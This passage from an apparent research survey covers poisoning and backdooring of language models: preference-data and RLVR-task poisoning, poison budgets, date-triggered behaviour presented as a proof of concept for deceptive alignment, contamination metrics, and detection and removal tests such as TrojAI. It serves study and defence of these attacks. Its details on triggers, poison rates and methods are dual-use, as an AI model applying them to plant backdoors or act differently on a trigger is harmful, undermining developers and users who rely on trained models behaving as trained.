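Poisoning about 212 comparisons (0.5%) was enough to make the reward model favour harmful answers when the trigger was present, and its ordinary accuracy did not reveal the problem. Getting the backdoor into the finished 7- and 13-billion-parameter models took about ten times as many, roughly 2,100 comparisons (5%). Poisoning 3% was enough in only two cases: when reinforcement learning made two passes over the prompts, and when the attacker poisoned only prompts about murder, though that backdoor worked mainly on that topic.

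Rando and Tramèr point out that the attacker can't label anything during reinforcement learning, so the language model has to write a harmful answer itself before the reward model can reward it. This explains RLHF's resistance to poisoning better than their suggestion that RLHF already has to tolerate disagreement among honest annotators. That suggestion doesn't fit well with how easily they corrupted the reward model.

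The 5% figure rests on assumptions that favor the attacker, namely that the developer reuses the attacker's prompts, including the trigger, for reinforcement learning and that nobody checks the labels. With fresh prompts, the trigger might never appear during that stage. The figure is also a percentage of the harmlessness data alone. Anthropic's basic set of helpfulness comparisons is about the same size, so the same poisoned comparisons would make up about 2.5% of the two sets combined.

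*Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) measured both conditions for success: a reward model that favours the target behaviour and a language model that sometimes produces it. The attack has no trigger. The attacker adds comparisons to a public dataset so that the final model will praise or criticise a chosen entity, such as Coca-Cola or refugees. The added comparisons made up 1% of one dataset and 4.6% of another. The developer also used the preferred answers for SFT, so the poison entered both SFT and reward model training.

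The reinforcement learning experiments used a simple method called best-of-N, in which the language model writes 32 answers to each prompt and trains on the one the reward model scores highest. After three rounds, 18 of the 24 attacks had succeeded, meaning that the target behaviour had become more common and appeared in at least 10% of answers. Praise was much easier to plant than criticism. In 10 of the 12 attacks aimed at praise, the model praised the entity in at least 95% of its answers, which any user would notice.

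With one exception, the attacks succeeded only if the reward model preferred poisoned answers to the original best answers at least 82.8% of the time. Every attack succeeded if the language model produced the target behaviour in more than 5.3% of its answers before reinforcement learning. Best-of-N selection helps to explain this. If each answer has a 5.3% chance of showing the behaviour, about 82% of prompts will have at least one such answer among the 32. If the chance is 0.1%, only 3% will, so even a thoroughly corrupted reward model will rarely have one to select.

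A small change in the reward model can also have a large effect on the final model. *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) studied an attacker who can only flip existing labels and wants the model to give longer answers, which cost more to generate. Its method, RankPoison, selects flips that favour longer answers while affecting safety as little as possible. The table compares RankPoison with random flips among comparisons where the longer answer had lost. Both methods flipped 5% of the labels.

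| | Clean | Random flips | RankPoison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model prefers the longer answer | 41.5% | 46.1% | 50.2% |
| Average answer length, in tokens | 63.1 | 73.5 | 85.6 |
| Answers longer than the clean model's | – | 57.1% | 73.1% |
| Harmful answers | 7.4% | 13.7% | 9.9% |

The poisoned reward model scored the longer answer higher half the time, so a tester who examined only that model would see no length bias. Yet the final model's answers were 36% longer on average. The tester could detect the problem only by comparing the poisoned reward model with the clean one, which tended to score shorter answers higher.

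Wang and colleagues also tried a backdoor triggered by questions that begin with "How". The poisoned model gave longer answers than the clean one to 70.2% of those questions and to 54.4% of other prompts. The 54.4% is hard to interpret without a second clean model, since answers from two separately trained clean models would also differ in length. The attacker in this study can see the whole dataset, which an ordinary annotator could not.

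### PoisonBench

These early studies each used their own models and goals. In *PoisonBench*, Fu and colleagues tested 22 models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, against the same two attacks. All the main tests used DPO, and the trigger was the sentence "What do you think?" at the end of the prompt.

In content injection, the attacker wants the model to mention a target (Tesla, Trump, Starbucks or immigration), so they rewrite the preferred answers in 3% of Anthropic's comparisons (about 4,800) to include it. In alignment deterioration, the attacker wants the model to become less helpful, truthful or honest, or worse at following instructions, so they swap the preferred and rejected answers in 5% of the comparisons (about 3,100) in UltraFeedback, another public dataset.

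Both attacks have two scores. For content injection, let f be the share of answers that mention the entity:

attack success = f(poisoned model, with trigger) − f(clean model)

stealth = 1 − |f(poisoned model, no trigger) − f(clean model)|

The first score subtracts the clean control's rate, which an ordinary attack success rate (ASR) does not. For alignment deterioration, f is the average quality score from a separate reward model, and attack success is the drop in that score. The two measures of attack success therefore have different units.

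The table gives attack success for content injection in six of the models, in percentage points.

| Model | Tesla | Trump | Starbucks | Immigration | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Llama-2-13B | 11.1 | 2.1 | 25.2 | 9.5 | 12.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.6 | 86.1 | 14.3 | 64.1 | 42.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4.3 | 95.9 | 94.9 | 72.4 | 66.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 77.4 | 83.7 | 72.1 | 79.9 | 78.3 |
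| Qwen-1.5-14B | 64.8 | 82.9 | 97.5 | 82.3 | 81.9 |

The choice of entity can matter as much as the choice of model, so a benchmark that tested only Tesla would rate Llama-2-7B as nearly immune. The trigger matters as well. On Llama-3-8B, eight triggers gave attack success for Tesla from 5.1 to 96.6 points, and the benchmark's standard trigger was among the weakest. (Other studies have poisoned preference data with less conventional triggers, such as the angry messages that Dutta and colleagues used.)

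Fu and colleagues describe the attacks as generally stealthy because most stealth scores are above 98%, but high scores mean less for rare entities. On Phi-2, mentions of immigration rose by 8.8 points with the trigger and 7.0 points without it. The model had barely learned to depend on the trigger, but the stealth score was still 93%.

Larger models were not consistently safer. In the Qwen-2.5 family, average attack success for content injection rose from 8.0 points at 0.5 billion parameters to 78.3 at 14 billion, with a dip at 3 billion, then fell to 54.0 at 32 billion. In Llama 2, it fell from 66.9 at 7 billion to 12.0 at 13 billion. Alignment deterioration increased steadily with size in Qwen-2.5, but larger models also started with higher scores. The 0.5-billion-parameter model lost 36 of its 46 helpfulness points and the 14-billion-parameter model lost 53 of its 65, which are similar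 proportions (78% and 82%).

Fu and colleagues also varied the poison rate from 0.01% to 5% and found what they call a log-linear relation between the rate and the frequency of the injected entity. For Tesla in Llama-3-8B, the fitted formula is:

log f = 143.37 × rate − 7.41

Each additional percentage point of poison multiplies the frequency by about four. The formula gives a frequency of 0.06% with no poison, 0.25% at a poison rate of 1%, 4.5% at 3% and 79% at 5%. A rate of 0.1% would raise the frequency only from 0.06% to 0.07%, which suggests nearly the opposite of the paper's conclusion that even minimal poison can substantially change a model's behaviour.

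The relation also fits some cases badly. At a rate of 3%, the formula for Tesla in Qwen-1.5-14B gives 6.5%, but the main experiment found 64.8%. The formula for Trump in Llama-3-8B gives 189%, which is impossible. The evidence supports a steep rise somewhere between 1% and 5%, but it doesn't support a single formula for the shape of that rise.

In a final experiment, the trigger was a line giving the current year, which was 2024 or 2025 in poisoned prompts and 2022 or 2023 in clean ones. Llama-3-8B's helpfulness score was about 63 for the years 2020 to 2023 and between 27 and 32 for 2024 to 2027, although 2026 and 2027 never appeared in training. Fu and colleagues present this as a proof of concept for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training and differently once people use it. The result supports a narrower claim, that the model learned from the attacker's data to behave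 differently on either side of a date and extended the pattern to later years.

### How many comparisons are enough?

Experiments can test only a few budgets, so some researchers have tried to calculate the number of corrupted comparisons that an attacker needs. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, consider an attacker who adds comparisons to a dataset in order to impose a complete "policy", meaning the model's probabilities for every answer to every prompt. Their analysis makes strong assumptions:

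- the attacker knows the clean data, the starting model and the training method;
- the attacker can find a pair of answers that differ in any way the attack requires;
- rewards, and the logarithms of the model's answer probabilities before normalization, are linear functions of known features.

If there is no clean data, the number of comparisons needed to impose a policy through DPO is approximately:

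n = λ(d − e)² / 0.28

Here d is the distance between the starting model's parameters and the target model's, e is the error the attacker will accept, and λ is how strongly training pulls the model back to its starting point. With λ = 1, d = 10 and e close to zero, the attacker needs about 360 comparisons. Doubling d quadruples the number of comparisons.

Clean data makes it much less certain how many comparisons the attacker needs. Nika and colleagues prove that a number proportional to the size of the clean dataset is enough, but not that the attacker needs that many. Their lower limit for DPO is the formula above minus the number of clean comparisons. With 1,000 clean comparisons, the example gives a negative limit, which doesn't rule out an attack of any size.

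*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) states that this result shows the attacker must add poison in proportion to the original data, which is a stronger claim than the result's theorems establish. The paper itself studies an attacker who can only flip labels in a dataset collected before training. It assumes DPO and the same kind of linear model, and the attacker again needs to know the data.

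Their main result extends the worked example above. In that example, an honest label widened the gap with a force of 0.27 and a flipped one narrowed it with a force of 0.73, a difference of exactly 1. The difference would be 1 whatever the scores were. Yang and colleagues prove that, in their setting, each flip likewise changes the gradient by a fixed amount that doesn't depend on the current model. An attacker therefore has a fixed collection of possible pushes and must find a subset that adds up to the right total. There may be no such subset, and finding out is computationally hard in general. If there is one, it must contain at least this many flips:

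flips ≥ (G − e) / 2β

G is how strongly the clean data would pull the model away from the attacker's target, e is the permitted error, this time in the gradient, and β is a constant in DPO. If G is 40, β is 0.1 and e is 0, the attacker needs at least 200 flips.

Doubling the dataset with similar comparisons would roughly double G, and so the minimum number of flips. An attacker who wants to change a model's general behaviour would therefore probably need to flip a share of the labels rather than a fixed number. A rare trigger may be an exception, which would fit the near-constant number of poisoned samples that Souly and colleagues found, but neither theory includes a test of this on a language model.

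### Is DPO safer than a reward model?

Nika and colleagues also find that DPO becomes harder to poison relative to RLHF as the attacker's target moves further from the starting model. However, this comparison uses their lower limit for DPO, so it is informative only when the clean dataset is small or the target is very distant. Real preference datasets contain tens or hundreds of thousands of comparisons.

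*PoisonBench* can't settle the question because it doesn't test any method with a separate reward model. It compares DPO with four other direct methods on Llama-2-7B. Average attack success ranged from 22.7 points for IPO to 30.0 for DPO. A version of DPO designed to tolerate mislabelled data did little better, at 28.6. IPO may have a drawback, because its helpfulness score without the trigger differed from the clean model's by 21 points, compared with 12 for DPO.

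The 3% poisoning rate that often worked in *PoisonBench* is not directly comparable to the 5% that Rando and Tramèr needed. Mentioning Starbucks is a much smaller change in behavior than complying with any harmful request, and the models and triggers also differed.

DPO can also leave a gap between learning a preference and acting on it. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) poisoned 10% of the comparisons to make models negative about AI. The models learned the preference in the poisoned pairs, but it carried over only partly to their answers to new prompts. Supervised fine-tuning has no such gap, since it trains the model to write the poisoned answer. When Fu and colleagues moved content injection to supervised fine-tuning, average attack success rose from 3.6 to 86.4 points on Phi-2 and from 42.5 to 95.3 on Llama-3-8B.

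These results concern poison that enters during preference learning, not backdoors planted earlier. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, DPO on clean data did not remove an earlier backdoor.

### Tasks with checkable answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has no annotator to corrupt, but *Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, April 2026) showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor through the training tasks alone. The researchers added 200 poisoned tasks, about 2% of the total, to sets of mathematics, science or programming problems. The program that checks the answers worked correctly throughout, but on the poisoned tasks, responses that complied with a harmful request were more likely to earn the reward.

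The table gives the ASR on harmful requests with the trigger, after training on mathematics.

| Model | Clean tasks only | With 200 poisoned tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 13.5% | 74.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.6% | 67.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.2% | 64.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 25.7% | 73.2% |
| Llama3-8B | 10.7% | 75.7% |

Across all three subjects, the average rose from 15% to 69%. Scores on ordinary tasks and on safety tests without the trigger stayed within about 1.5 points of the scores of models trained on clean tasks. The same 200 poisoned tasks were about equally effective in training sets of different sizes, so the number of poisoned tasks again mattered more than their share of the training set.

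Some of the effect comes from the trigger, which is a long set of instructions rather than a single word. On one set of harmful requests, the original Qwen2.5-7B complied 2% of the time without the trigger and 18% with it, while the poisoned model complied 59% of the time with it. The backdoor therefore accounts for about 41 points of the 57-point increase from 2% to 59%. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that such a long trigger is easier to detect.

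They also compared three ways of planting the backdoor. About 50 poisoned SFT examples matched the effect of 200 poisoned checkable tasks, while RLHF was the hardest to poison. But with 200 examples each, the backdoor from checkable tasks worked much more often on unfamiliar kinds of harmful request, with an ASR of 82% compared with 39% for SFT. They suggest that SFT teaches specific answers, whereas reinforcement learning strengthens harmful behaviour that the model could already produce.

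### What a feedback benchmark must fix

The studies give their attackers very different powers.

| Study | Who is corrupt | What they can change | Poisoned share | What the study scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | Annotator | Prompts and labels | 0.5% to 10% | Reward model and final model |
| Wang and colleagues | Annotator who can see all the data | Labels | 1% to 20% | Reward model and final model |
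| Baumgärtner and colleagues | Contributor to a public dataset | Adds whole comparisons | 1% or 4.6% | Reward model and final model |
| Fu and colleagues | Annotator or data supplier | Prompts, answers and labels | 0.01% to 5% | Final model |
| Guo and colleagues | Task supplier | Tasks | About 2% | Final model |

A benchmark should test each kind of attacker separately, including two that are missing from the table, ordinary users and automated judges. Rando and Tramèr warn that developers may automatically train on feedback from chat services open to millions of people, and those users may be able to rate an answer without choosing what it is compared with. A single corrupt automated judge could label every comparison, so the number of wrong labels would depend on how often its bias applied.

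The benchmark should state both the share of human annotators who are corrupt and the share of labels they corrupt. These studies simulate corruption by altering a share of the data, so they don't show how many people the attack would require. The two shares can differ greatly when several annotators judge each comparison. If 5% of annotators are corrupt and three randomly assigned people vote on each pair of answers, corrupt annotators hold a majority on 0.7% of comparisons. If they coordinate to work in pairs on the same comparisons, they can control 7.5%.

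How the developer resolves disagreements between annotators also matters, because honest mistakes help the attacker. If honest annotators choose the better answer 70% of the time, a majority vote of three is wrong 22% of the time. Replacing one of them with someone who always chooses the worse answer raises the error rate to 51%. A benchmark should therefore use realistic rates of disagreement and specify whether the developer takes a majority vote, discards split decisions or sends them to a trusted reviewer. In Anthropic's dataset, the person who wrote each prompt also judged the answers alone, which is the easiest case for an attacker.

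A benchmark for feedback poisoning should score the final model and the reward model, if there is one, against clean controls. It should also report how often the language model produces the target behaviour before reinforcement learning begins. Otherwise, a failed attack could mean either that the training method resisted the poison or that the language model never produced the behaviour for the corrupted reward model to reward.

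## How can the spread of contamination be measured reliably?

"Contamination" of a dataset or model can mean how much poison an attacker put into the data, how much remained after the developer filtered it, or how much it changed the finished model's behaviour. These quantities can differ by orders of magnitude, and measuring only one of them reveals little about the other two.

### From placed poison to a changed model

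Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, measured them separately for public comment sections, where outsiders can add text to web pages they don't own. Their estimate of how much poison gets into a pretraining corpus, which they call HalfLife, multiplies three probabilities:

P(poison included) = P(page accepts comments) × P(text extraction keeps the comment) × P(filters keep the page)

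They found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. To avoid posting on live sites, they replaced existing comments in archived pages with their own text. The software that reduces a page to plain text kept 71.9% of these comments, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the filters for length, repetition, language and quality. So:

3.4% × 71.9% × 5.5% ≈ 0.13%

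At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the corpus, which was enough for Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor. The true number of attempts is probably higher, because some comment sections require an account or have a moderator. Outsiders can also place advertisements on many pages, but Graf and colleagues found that the extracted text does not include their content, so poison placed this way would not reach the corpus.

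The share of poison that a filter removes can also be misleading. The filters removed 94.5% of the poisoned documents that reached them, but also 92.8% of the documents with ordinary comments. Filtering therefore lowered the ratio of poisoned documents to documents with ordinary comments by only about a quarter.

In a separate experiment, Graf and colleagues measured the effect on behaviour. They pretrained models with poison making up 0.001% to 0.1% of the tokens, then tested whether the models had come to prefer one of two companies, such as Boeing and Airbus. These rates aren't directly comparable with the 0.13%, which is a share of pages. The poisoned comments averaged 37.5 words, so in a corpus of 750-word documents where 0.13% contained one such comment, the poison would make up about 0.007% of the words.

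Graf and colleagues found that after supervised fine-tuning on clean data, the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the shift in preference, while a model with 709 million kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues found that larger models ended up with stronger backdoors. These results don't necessarily conflict, because Graf and colleagues compared the probabilities of two answers, while Hu and colleagues counted how often a command appeared.

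### Infection rate and spillover rate

The infection rate describes data that a model has generated, while the spillover rate describes a model's behaviour on tasks that the attacker did not target:

infection rate = generated items that visibly carry the poison ÷ all generated items

spillover rate = outputs on other tasks that contain the target content ÷ all outputs on other tasks

Sun and colleagues use the spillover rate instead of a false trigger rate (FTR). They describe spillover as below 0.5%, but that figure is an average over 12 models. Spillover averaged 1.33% for Mistral-7B and 1.38% for Llama-3.1-8B, and reached 6.6% in the worst single configuration.

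When a developer uses a poisoned model to generate data, the two rates are connected. If p is the share of the developer's prompts that belong to the target task, the expected infection rate is:

p × ASR + (1 − p) × spillover rate

An infection rate is hard to interpret without a description of the prompts. Qwen-3-8B had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 46.5% on poems and a spillover rate of 0.16%, so its expected infection rate is 0.6% if 1% of the developer's prompts ask for poems and 23% if half of them do.

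A low infection rate can still mean a large number of poisoned items. If a developer generates 50,000 items and the infection rate is 0.1%:

50,000 × 0.001 = 50 poisoned items

Fifty infected items is about as many as Souly and colleagues needed to make GPT-3.5-turbo switch to German. But these items can pass on a backdoor only if they link the trigger to the target behaviour. Suppose the generator refuses to answer whenever a prompt contains "qzv7". Fifty refusals of ordinary questions might make the student refuse slightly more often in general, but they would teach it nothing about "qzv7". If the trigger is instead a topic, such as a politician, a question about that politician paired with an answer praising them contains both the trigger and the behaviour. A study should count all the infected items and, separately, those that contain both.

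A measured infection rate of zero does not rule out an effect. The sample may be too small. If a tester finds no infected items among 4,000, the true rate could still be about 0.075%, or 37 items in a dataset of 50,000. The test may also fail to detect the poison. Draganov and colleagues removed every answer in which their filters detected the target, which made the measured infection rate zero by design, yet in one case the student model trained on the remaining answers named the target 96% of the time.

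The size of such an effect also depends on which answers count. Draganov and colleagues counted answers that named the exact target and, separately, answers that named it or something closely related, such as Christianity for Catholicism. After another model rewrote the pro-Stalin data, GPT-4.1 scored 8% on the narrow measure and 37% on the broad one. A tester using only the narrow measure might conclude that rewriting had nearly eliminated the effect. The researchers also asked the student models for their least favourite things, to check that the models weren't just naming the target more often in every context.

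### Success in one attempt or in many

Pass@k is the share of prompts on which the target behaviour appears at least once in k attempts. If every prompt had the same chance p of success on each attempt, then:

Pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For the largest model of Hu and colleagues, Pass@32 was 92.7% when the trigger was a file path containing a company's name. Solving for p gives:

p = 1 − (1 − 0.927)^(1/32) ≈ 8%

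The actual single-attempt rate, which Hu and colleagues report in an appendix, was 50.9%. The formula fails because prompts differ in how often they succeed. A prompt that succeeds half the time is almost certain to succeed at least once in 32 attempts, so Pass@32 stays below 100% because of prompts that hardly ever succeed. If the chance of success were 56% on nine prompts in ten and 1% on the rest, Pass@32 would be 92.8% and the single-attempt rate would be 50.5%, close to both real figures.

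The equal-chance calculation gives the lowest single-attempt rate that fits a given Pass@k. The highest possible rate equals Pass@k and occurs when each prompt either always succeeds or never does. A Pass@32 of 92.7% therefore fits any single-attempt rate from 8% to 92.7%. The table compares the calculation with the measured rates after reinforcement learning, averaged over three training runs.

| Trigger and model size | Pass@32 | One attempt, if all prompts were equal | One attempt, measured |
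|---|---|---|---|
| Company path, 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| Company path, 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 2.3% | 10.9% |
| Company path, 4 billion | 92.7% | 7.9% | 50.9% |
| Rare string, 4 billion | 10.5% | 0.3% | 1.8% |

Pass@32 also understates how much the backdoors differ in effectiveness. In the largest model, the company path is about 9 times as effective as the rare string when measured by Pass@32, but 28 times as effective in a single attempt.

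A real attacker gets many attempts, but 32 attempts at one prompt are not equivalent to one attempt with each of 32 users, whose prompts would all differ. A study can report both measures without generating more responses, since both come from the same 32.

ASR and FTR should be measured over the same number of attempts per prompt. On untriggered versions of the rare-string tasks, the poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06% of single responses, but they produced it at least once in 32 attempts on up to 1.0% of prompts. Comparing a Pass@32 success rate with a single-response FTR therefore makes a backdoor look more selective than it is.

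### Sampling error

Zhan and colleagues found no false triggers on 100 clean prompts at any checkpoint they tested during reinforcement learning. A model with a true FTR of 3% would produce the same result about 5% of the time, because 0.97^100 ≈ 0.05. When a test finds no false triggers, the upper 95% confidence limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of prompts, so ruling out an FTR above 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts. Reusing the same 100 prompts at each checkpoint adds little evidence, since a prompt that causes no false trigger at one checkpoint will probably cause none at the next.

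Small samples also make it hard to detect change. In one test, the ASR of the 30-billion-parameter model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, again on 100 prompts. The 95% intervals, roughly 3% to 12% and 7% to 20%, overlap. If the two results came from separate sets of prompts, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in seven.

However, both tests used the same prompts, so the strength of the evidence depends on which prompts gave different results. If the original six successes remained and six more appeared, a change this lopsided would happen by chance about 3% of the time. If the original six disappeared and 12 new ones appeared, the probability would be 24%. The totals are the same in both cases, so a study needs to publish the result for each prompt.

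This rise also came from just one of 12 comparisons across models, attacks and trigger positions. Another showed a rise of eight points, and the remaining ten showed changes of at most two points. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the increases are reproducible. Their results support the claim that reinforcement learning often leaves a backdoor in place, but are weak evidence that it strengthens one.

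Draganov and colleagues calculated each rate from 50 questions, so for GPT-4.1 Mini and Reagan, the drop from 78% to 68% after filtering by an informed judge is a difference of five answers. Before that filtering, the same student scored 78% on the narrow measure and 64% on the broad one. These scores can't both come from the same answers, because every answer that meets the narrow definition also meets the broad one. They presumably come from separate samples, in which case the 14-point gap could be mostly noise.

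### Clean controls and repeated runs

Some target behaviours are common without any poison. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, an unmodified Qwen2.5-7B named the wolf as its favourite animal 8.9% of the time. In one setting, students trained on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves named the wolf 9.1% of the time. Without the baseline, that result could look like a small success for the attack.

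The control also has to be given the same test. Most of the students were trained with Qwen's default system prompt, which tells the model that it is Qwen. Under a test prompt calling the model ChatGPT instead, these students named the wolf 15% to 20% of the time, about double the 8.9% figure. The wording of the test prompt probably explains most of the rise, because students trained with no system prompt gave nearly the same rates under the ChatGPT prompt.

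Sun and colleagues checked the original models for spillover before any fine-tuning and found none. A model fine-tuned on clean data would be a stronger control, because clean fine-tuning can also change what a model writes. A control is even more important for the poem task, since one of the fixed targets was the word "birds", which many ordinary poems contain.

Hu and colleagues trained only one clean control at each model size. This is probably enough when the target is a command containing a specific web address. For a common behaviour such as refusing or writing insecure code, a study needs several clean controls to show how much they vary.

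Poisoned models also vary from run to run. Among the three 1.7-billion-parameter models that Hu and colleagues poisoned with the company path, the single-attempt rate after reinforcement learning ranged from 1.5% to 25.7%. Each rate comes from about 1,000 prompts, so it is fairly precise, but it describes one trained model rather than the attack in general. In their runs with smaller budgets, the model trained on 2,500 poisoned documents had a higher Pass@32 (1.4%) than the one trained on 50,000 (0.8%). They attribute this to having only one run at each budget.

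Repeating training on a single dataset may not be enough. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* reports that most of the variation came from the random seed used to generate the data, and much less from the training seed. Sun and colleagues tested three data seeds on three models. The standard deviation averaged below 7 points, but it was 16.2 points for one person's name on Gemma-2-9B, where the mean ASR was 63.7%. With only three runs, the 95% interval around that mean extends about 40 points in each direction.

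### Errors by automated graders

A text search can miss answers that nearly match the target. Sun and colleagues searched for whole words, so their grader missed "Guatemalan" when the target was "Guatemala". In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, student models trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher model often named the wolverine. A search for "wolf" does not count that answer, and it is unclear whether it should.

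Hu and colleagues used a judge model to check the commands that their text search matched. The judge classified 98.5% of the matches for the company path and 93.7% of those for the rare string as commands that would download and run the script. This shows that few matches were false successes. It does not show how many working commands the search missed, because they gave the judge only matched responses.

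False alarms matter most when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a model's true FTR is 0.1%, and a grader catches 95% of real cases but also flags 1% of normal answers:

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 99.9% ≈ 1.1%

The measured rate is 11 times the true one, and about nine in ten of the flagged answers are mistakes. If a tester knows both error rates, the correction is:

true rate = (measured rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

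When a behaviour is rare, a small error in the estimated false alarm rate can change the corrected FTR a lot. If the tester estimated the false alarm rate at 0.9% instead of 1%, the corrected FTR would double to 0.2%. Reading every flagged answer is safer than relying on the correction.

Draganov and colleagues tested a judge model that had no description of the attack. It flagged 7.8% of a clean dataset but at most 1.2% of the poisoned ones, which the attackers had already filtered with the same model. A judge with that many false positives cannot measure an infection rate of 0.1%.

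### Measures to report at every stage

- Poison placed and poison left after filtering, in items and tokens, with the share of clean data that the filter removed
- Infection rate of any generated data, with the number of items checked and the number that link trigger and behaviour
- ASR and FTR (or spillover rate) for a single attempt, plus Pass@k for both if the study uses it
- The counts behind each rate, a 95% confidence interval, and the result for each prompt
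- The same measurements for a clean control at the same stage
- Results for each run separately, with different seeds for the data and the training
- The grader's detection and false alarm rates, from answers at that stage that a person has labelled

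## How are detection and removal tested?

A tester has to know the trigger to measure an attack success rate (ASR). A defender usually doesn't know it, and may not even know whether the model has a backdoor. People who design a test of a defence therefore have to keep the trigger secret from the defender. They also have to decide whether to provide the training data, the weights, some clean examples, a known-clean model of the same kind, or a description of the behaviour to look for.

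### What the defender is given

In *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, Kim and Lee (2026) compared four defences that need different resources. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the Alpaca instructions with 20% of the examples poisoned, so that a trigger made the model rude. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent for four triggers.

| Defence | What the defender needs | Rare token | Fixed sentence | Sentence structure | AI writing style |
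|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 83.5 | 96.3 | 96.3 | 83.5 |
| Delete odd words from the prompt | A second language model | 29.4 | 80.6 | 86.6 | 53.7 |
| Clean fine-tuning | 128 clean examples | 80.3 | 91.3 | 94.5 | 1.8 |
| Mix in weights from a clean model | 128 clean examples and a clean model | 10.1 | 41.3 | 80.3 | 0.5 |
| Kim and Lee's method | 128 clean examples and control of the original training | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

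In Kim and Lee's method, the developer plants four harmless backdoors in the training data and then trains the model to ignore their triggers, which removes the attacker's backdoor along with the developer's. The method requires control over the model's original training, which someone who downloads a finished model doesn't have. On Qwen3-8B, 77% to 81% of the answers to ordinary prompts were good after this defence, compared with 85% to 88% after mixing in clean weights.

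A defence can work without reducing the ASR to zero, because an unpoisoned model may also show the target behaviour. When that behaviour was refusal, an unpoisoned Llama 2 "refused" 33% of the prompts with the sentence-structure trigger. Rewriting a prompt to fit the structure can garble the question, leaving the model with nothing to answer.

### How TrojAI ran its tests

The US intelligence research agency IARPA designed its TrojAI programme for a defender who receives a finished model and no training data. The programme started in 2020 with detection and added removal in 2022. Its final report, by Reese and colleagues, came out in January 2026.

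For each round, a test team led by the US standards institute NIST built a set of clean and backdoored reference models. The team trained models from scratch where it could, because models fine-tuned from the same starting point stay similar, so a detector can look for what the fine-tuning changed. Training large language models from scratch was too expensive, so the team fine-tuned public ones. It left out models that did their ordinary task badly or had unreliable backdoors. It also trained models to resist adversarial examples, which detectors could otherwise mistake for triggers.

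Contestants received labelled models for developing their detectors, 1,656 in one 2021 round but only 12 in the first round on large language models. The test models stayed on NIST's computers. Teams submitted their detectors as software packages, which NIST ran on machines with no network connection. This prevented contestants from examining the test models by hand, since the programme was meant to produce detectors that work automatically. Teams could submit about every 12 hours, so they might gradually tune a detector to the test set. NIST kept a third set of models, the holdout, to check for this.

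A detector estimates the probability that a model has a backdoor. NIST first scored these estimates by cross-entropy, the negative log of the probability that the detector gave to the right answer. A detector that gives a clean model a 90% chance of having a backdoor scores 2.3 (lower is better). One that gives it a 99.9% chance scores 6.9, although both wrongly label the model as backdoored. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities to avoid such penalties.

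NIST later switched its main measure from cross-entropy to AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1. A detector can beat guessing on AUC but not on cross-entropy. In a round on botnet traffic, one detector had an AUC of 0.72, but its cross-entropy was 0.97, worse than the 0.69 it would have scored by answering "50%" for every model.

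### Reading the weights or reconstructing the trigger

One of the two main approaches TrojAI's teams settled on is weight analysis, which looks for traces of the backdoor in the model's weights without running the model. Suppose a patch makes a classifier label any picture as a frog. The weights leading to the frog class then tend to have an unusually large sum, because that class has to accept any picture that contains the patch. More general detectors calculate many statistics for each layer and use a second classifier, trained on labelled reference models, to recognise suspicious combinations.

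One team's detector was fast, checking all the models in under an hour in six of seven rounds. But Reese and colleagues report that detection performance falls as models grow, because larger models leave more room for a backdoor to be spread across many small changes.

Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct a backdoor's trigger from the model's behaviour by searching for a single small change that gives many different inputs the same wrong answer. Such a change should be easier to find in a backdoored model than in a clean one. The search can be very slow. In a 2022 round on object detection, existing methods took about 50 hours per model, but the time limit was ten minutes, so a team had to develop a faster method.

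Triggers are harder to search for in text than in images because words, unlike pixels, can't be changed in small steps. A method called BAIT avoids this problem by reconstructing the target behaviour instead of the trigger. If a model has learned to output a fixed sentence when triggered, the first word of that sentence makes the rest unusually likely, even without the trigger. BAIT tries every token as the first word and checks whether a sentence follows with high probability.

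The table gives AUCs for both approaches. The weight-analysis figures come from one team, and the trigger-inversion figures are the best that Reese and colleagues list.

| Task | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification, 2020–21 (four rounds) | – | 0.91 to 0.93 |
| Image classification, 2022 | – | 0.86 |
| Language tasks, 2021–22 (five rounds) | – | 0.92 to 0.95 |
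| Question answering, 2023 | 0.95 | – |
| Object detection, 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2023 (two rounds) | 0.99 and 0.95 | 1.00 and 1.00 |
| Android malware, 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Botnet traffic, 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Large language models, 2024 | – | 1.00 |

The right-hand column makes trigger inversion look slightly better than it is. In the reinforcement learning rounds, the winning method measured how strongly the model's outputs responded to small changes in its inputs, without reconstructing a trigger.

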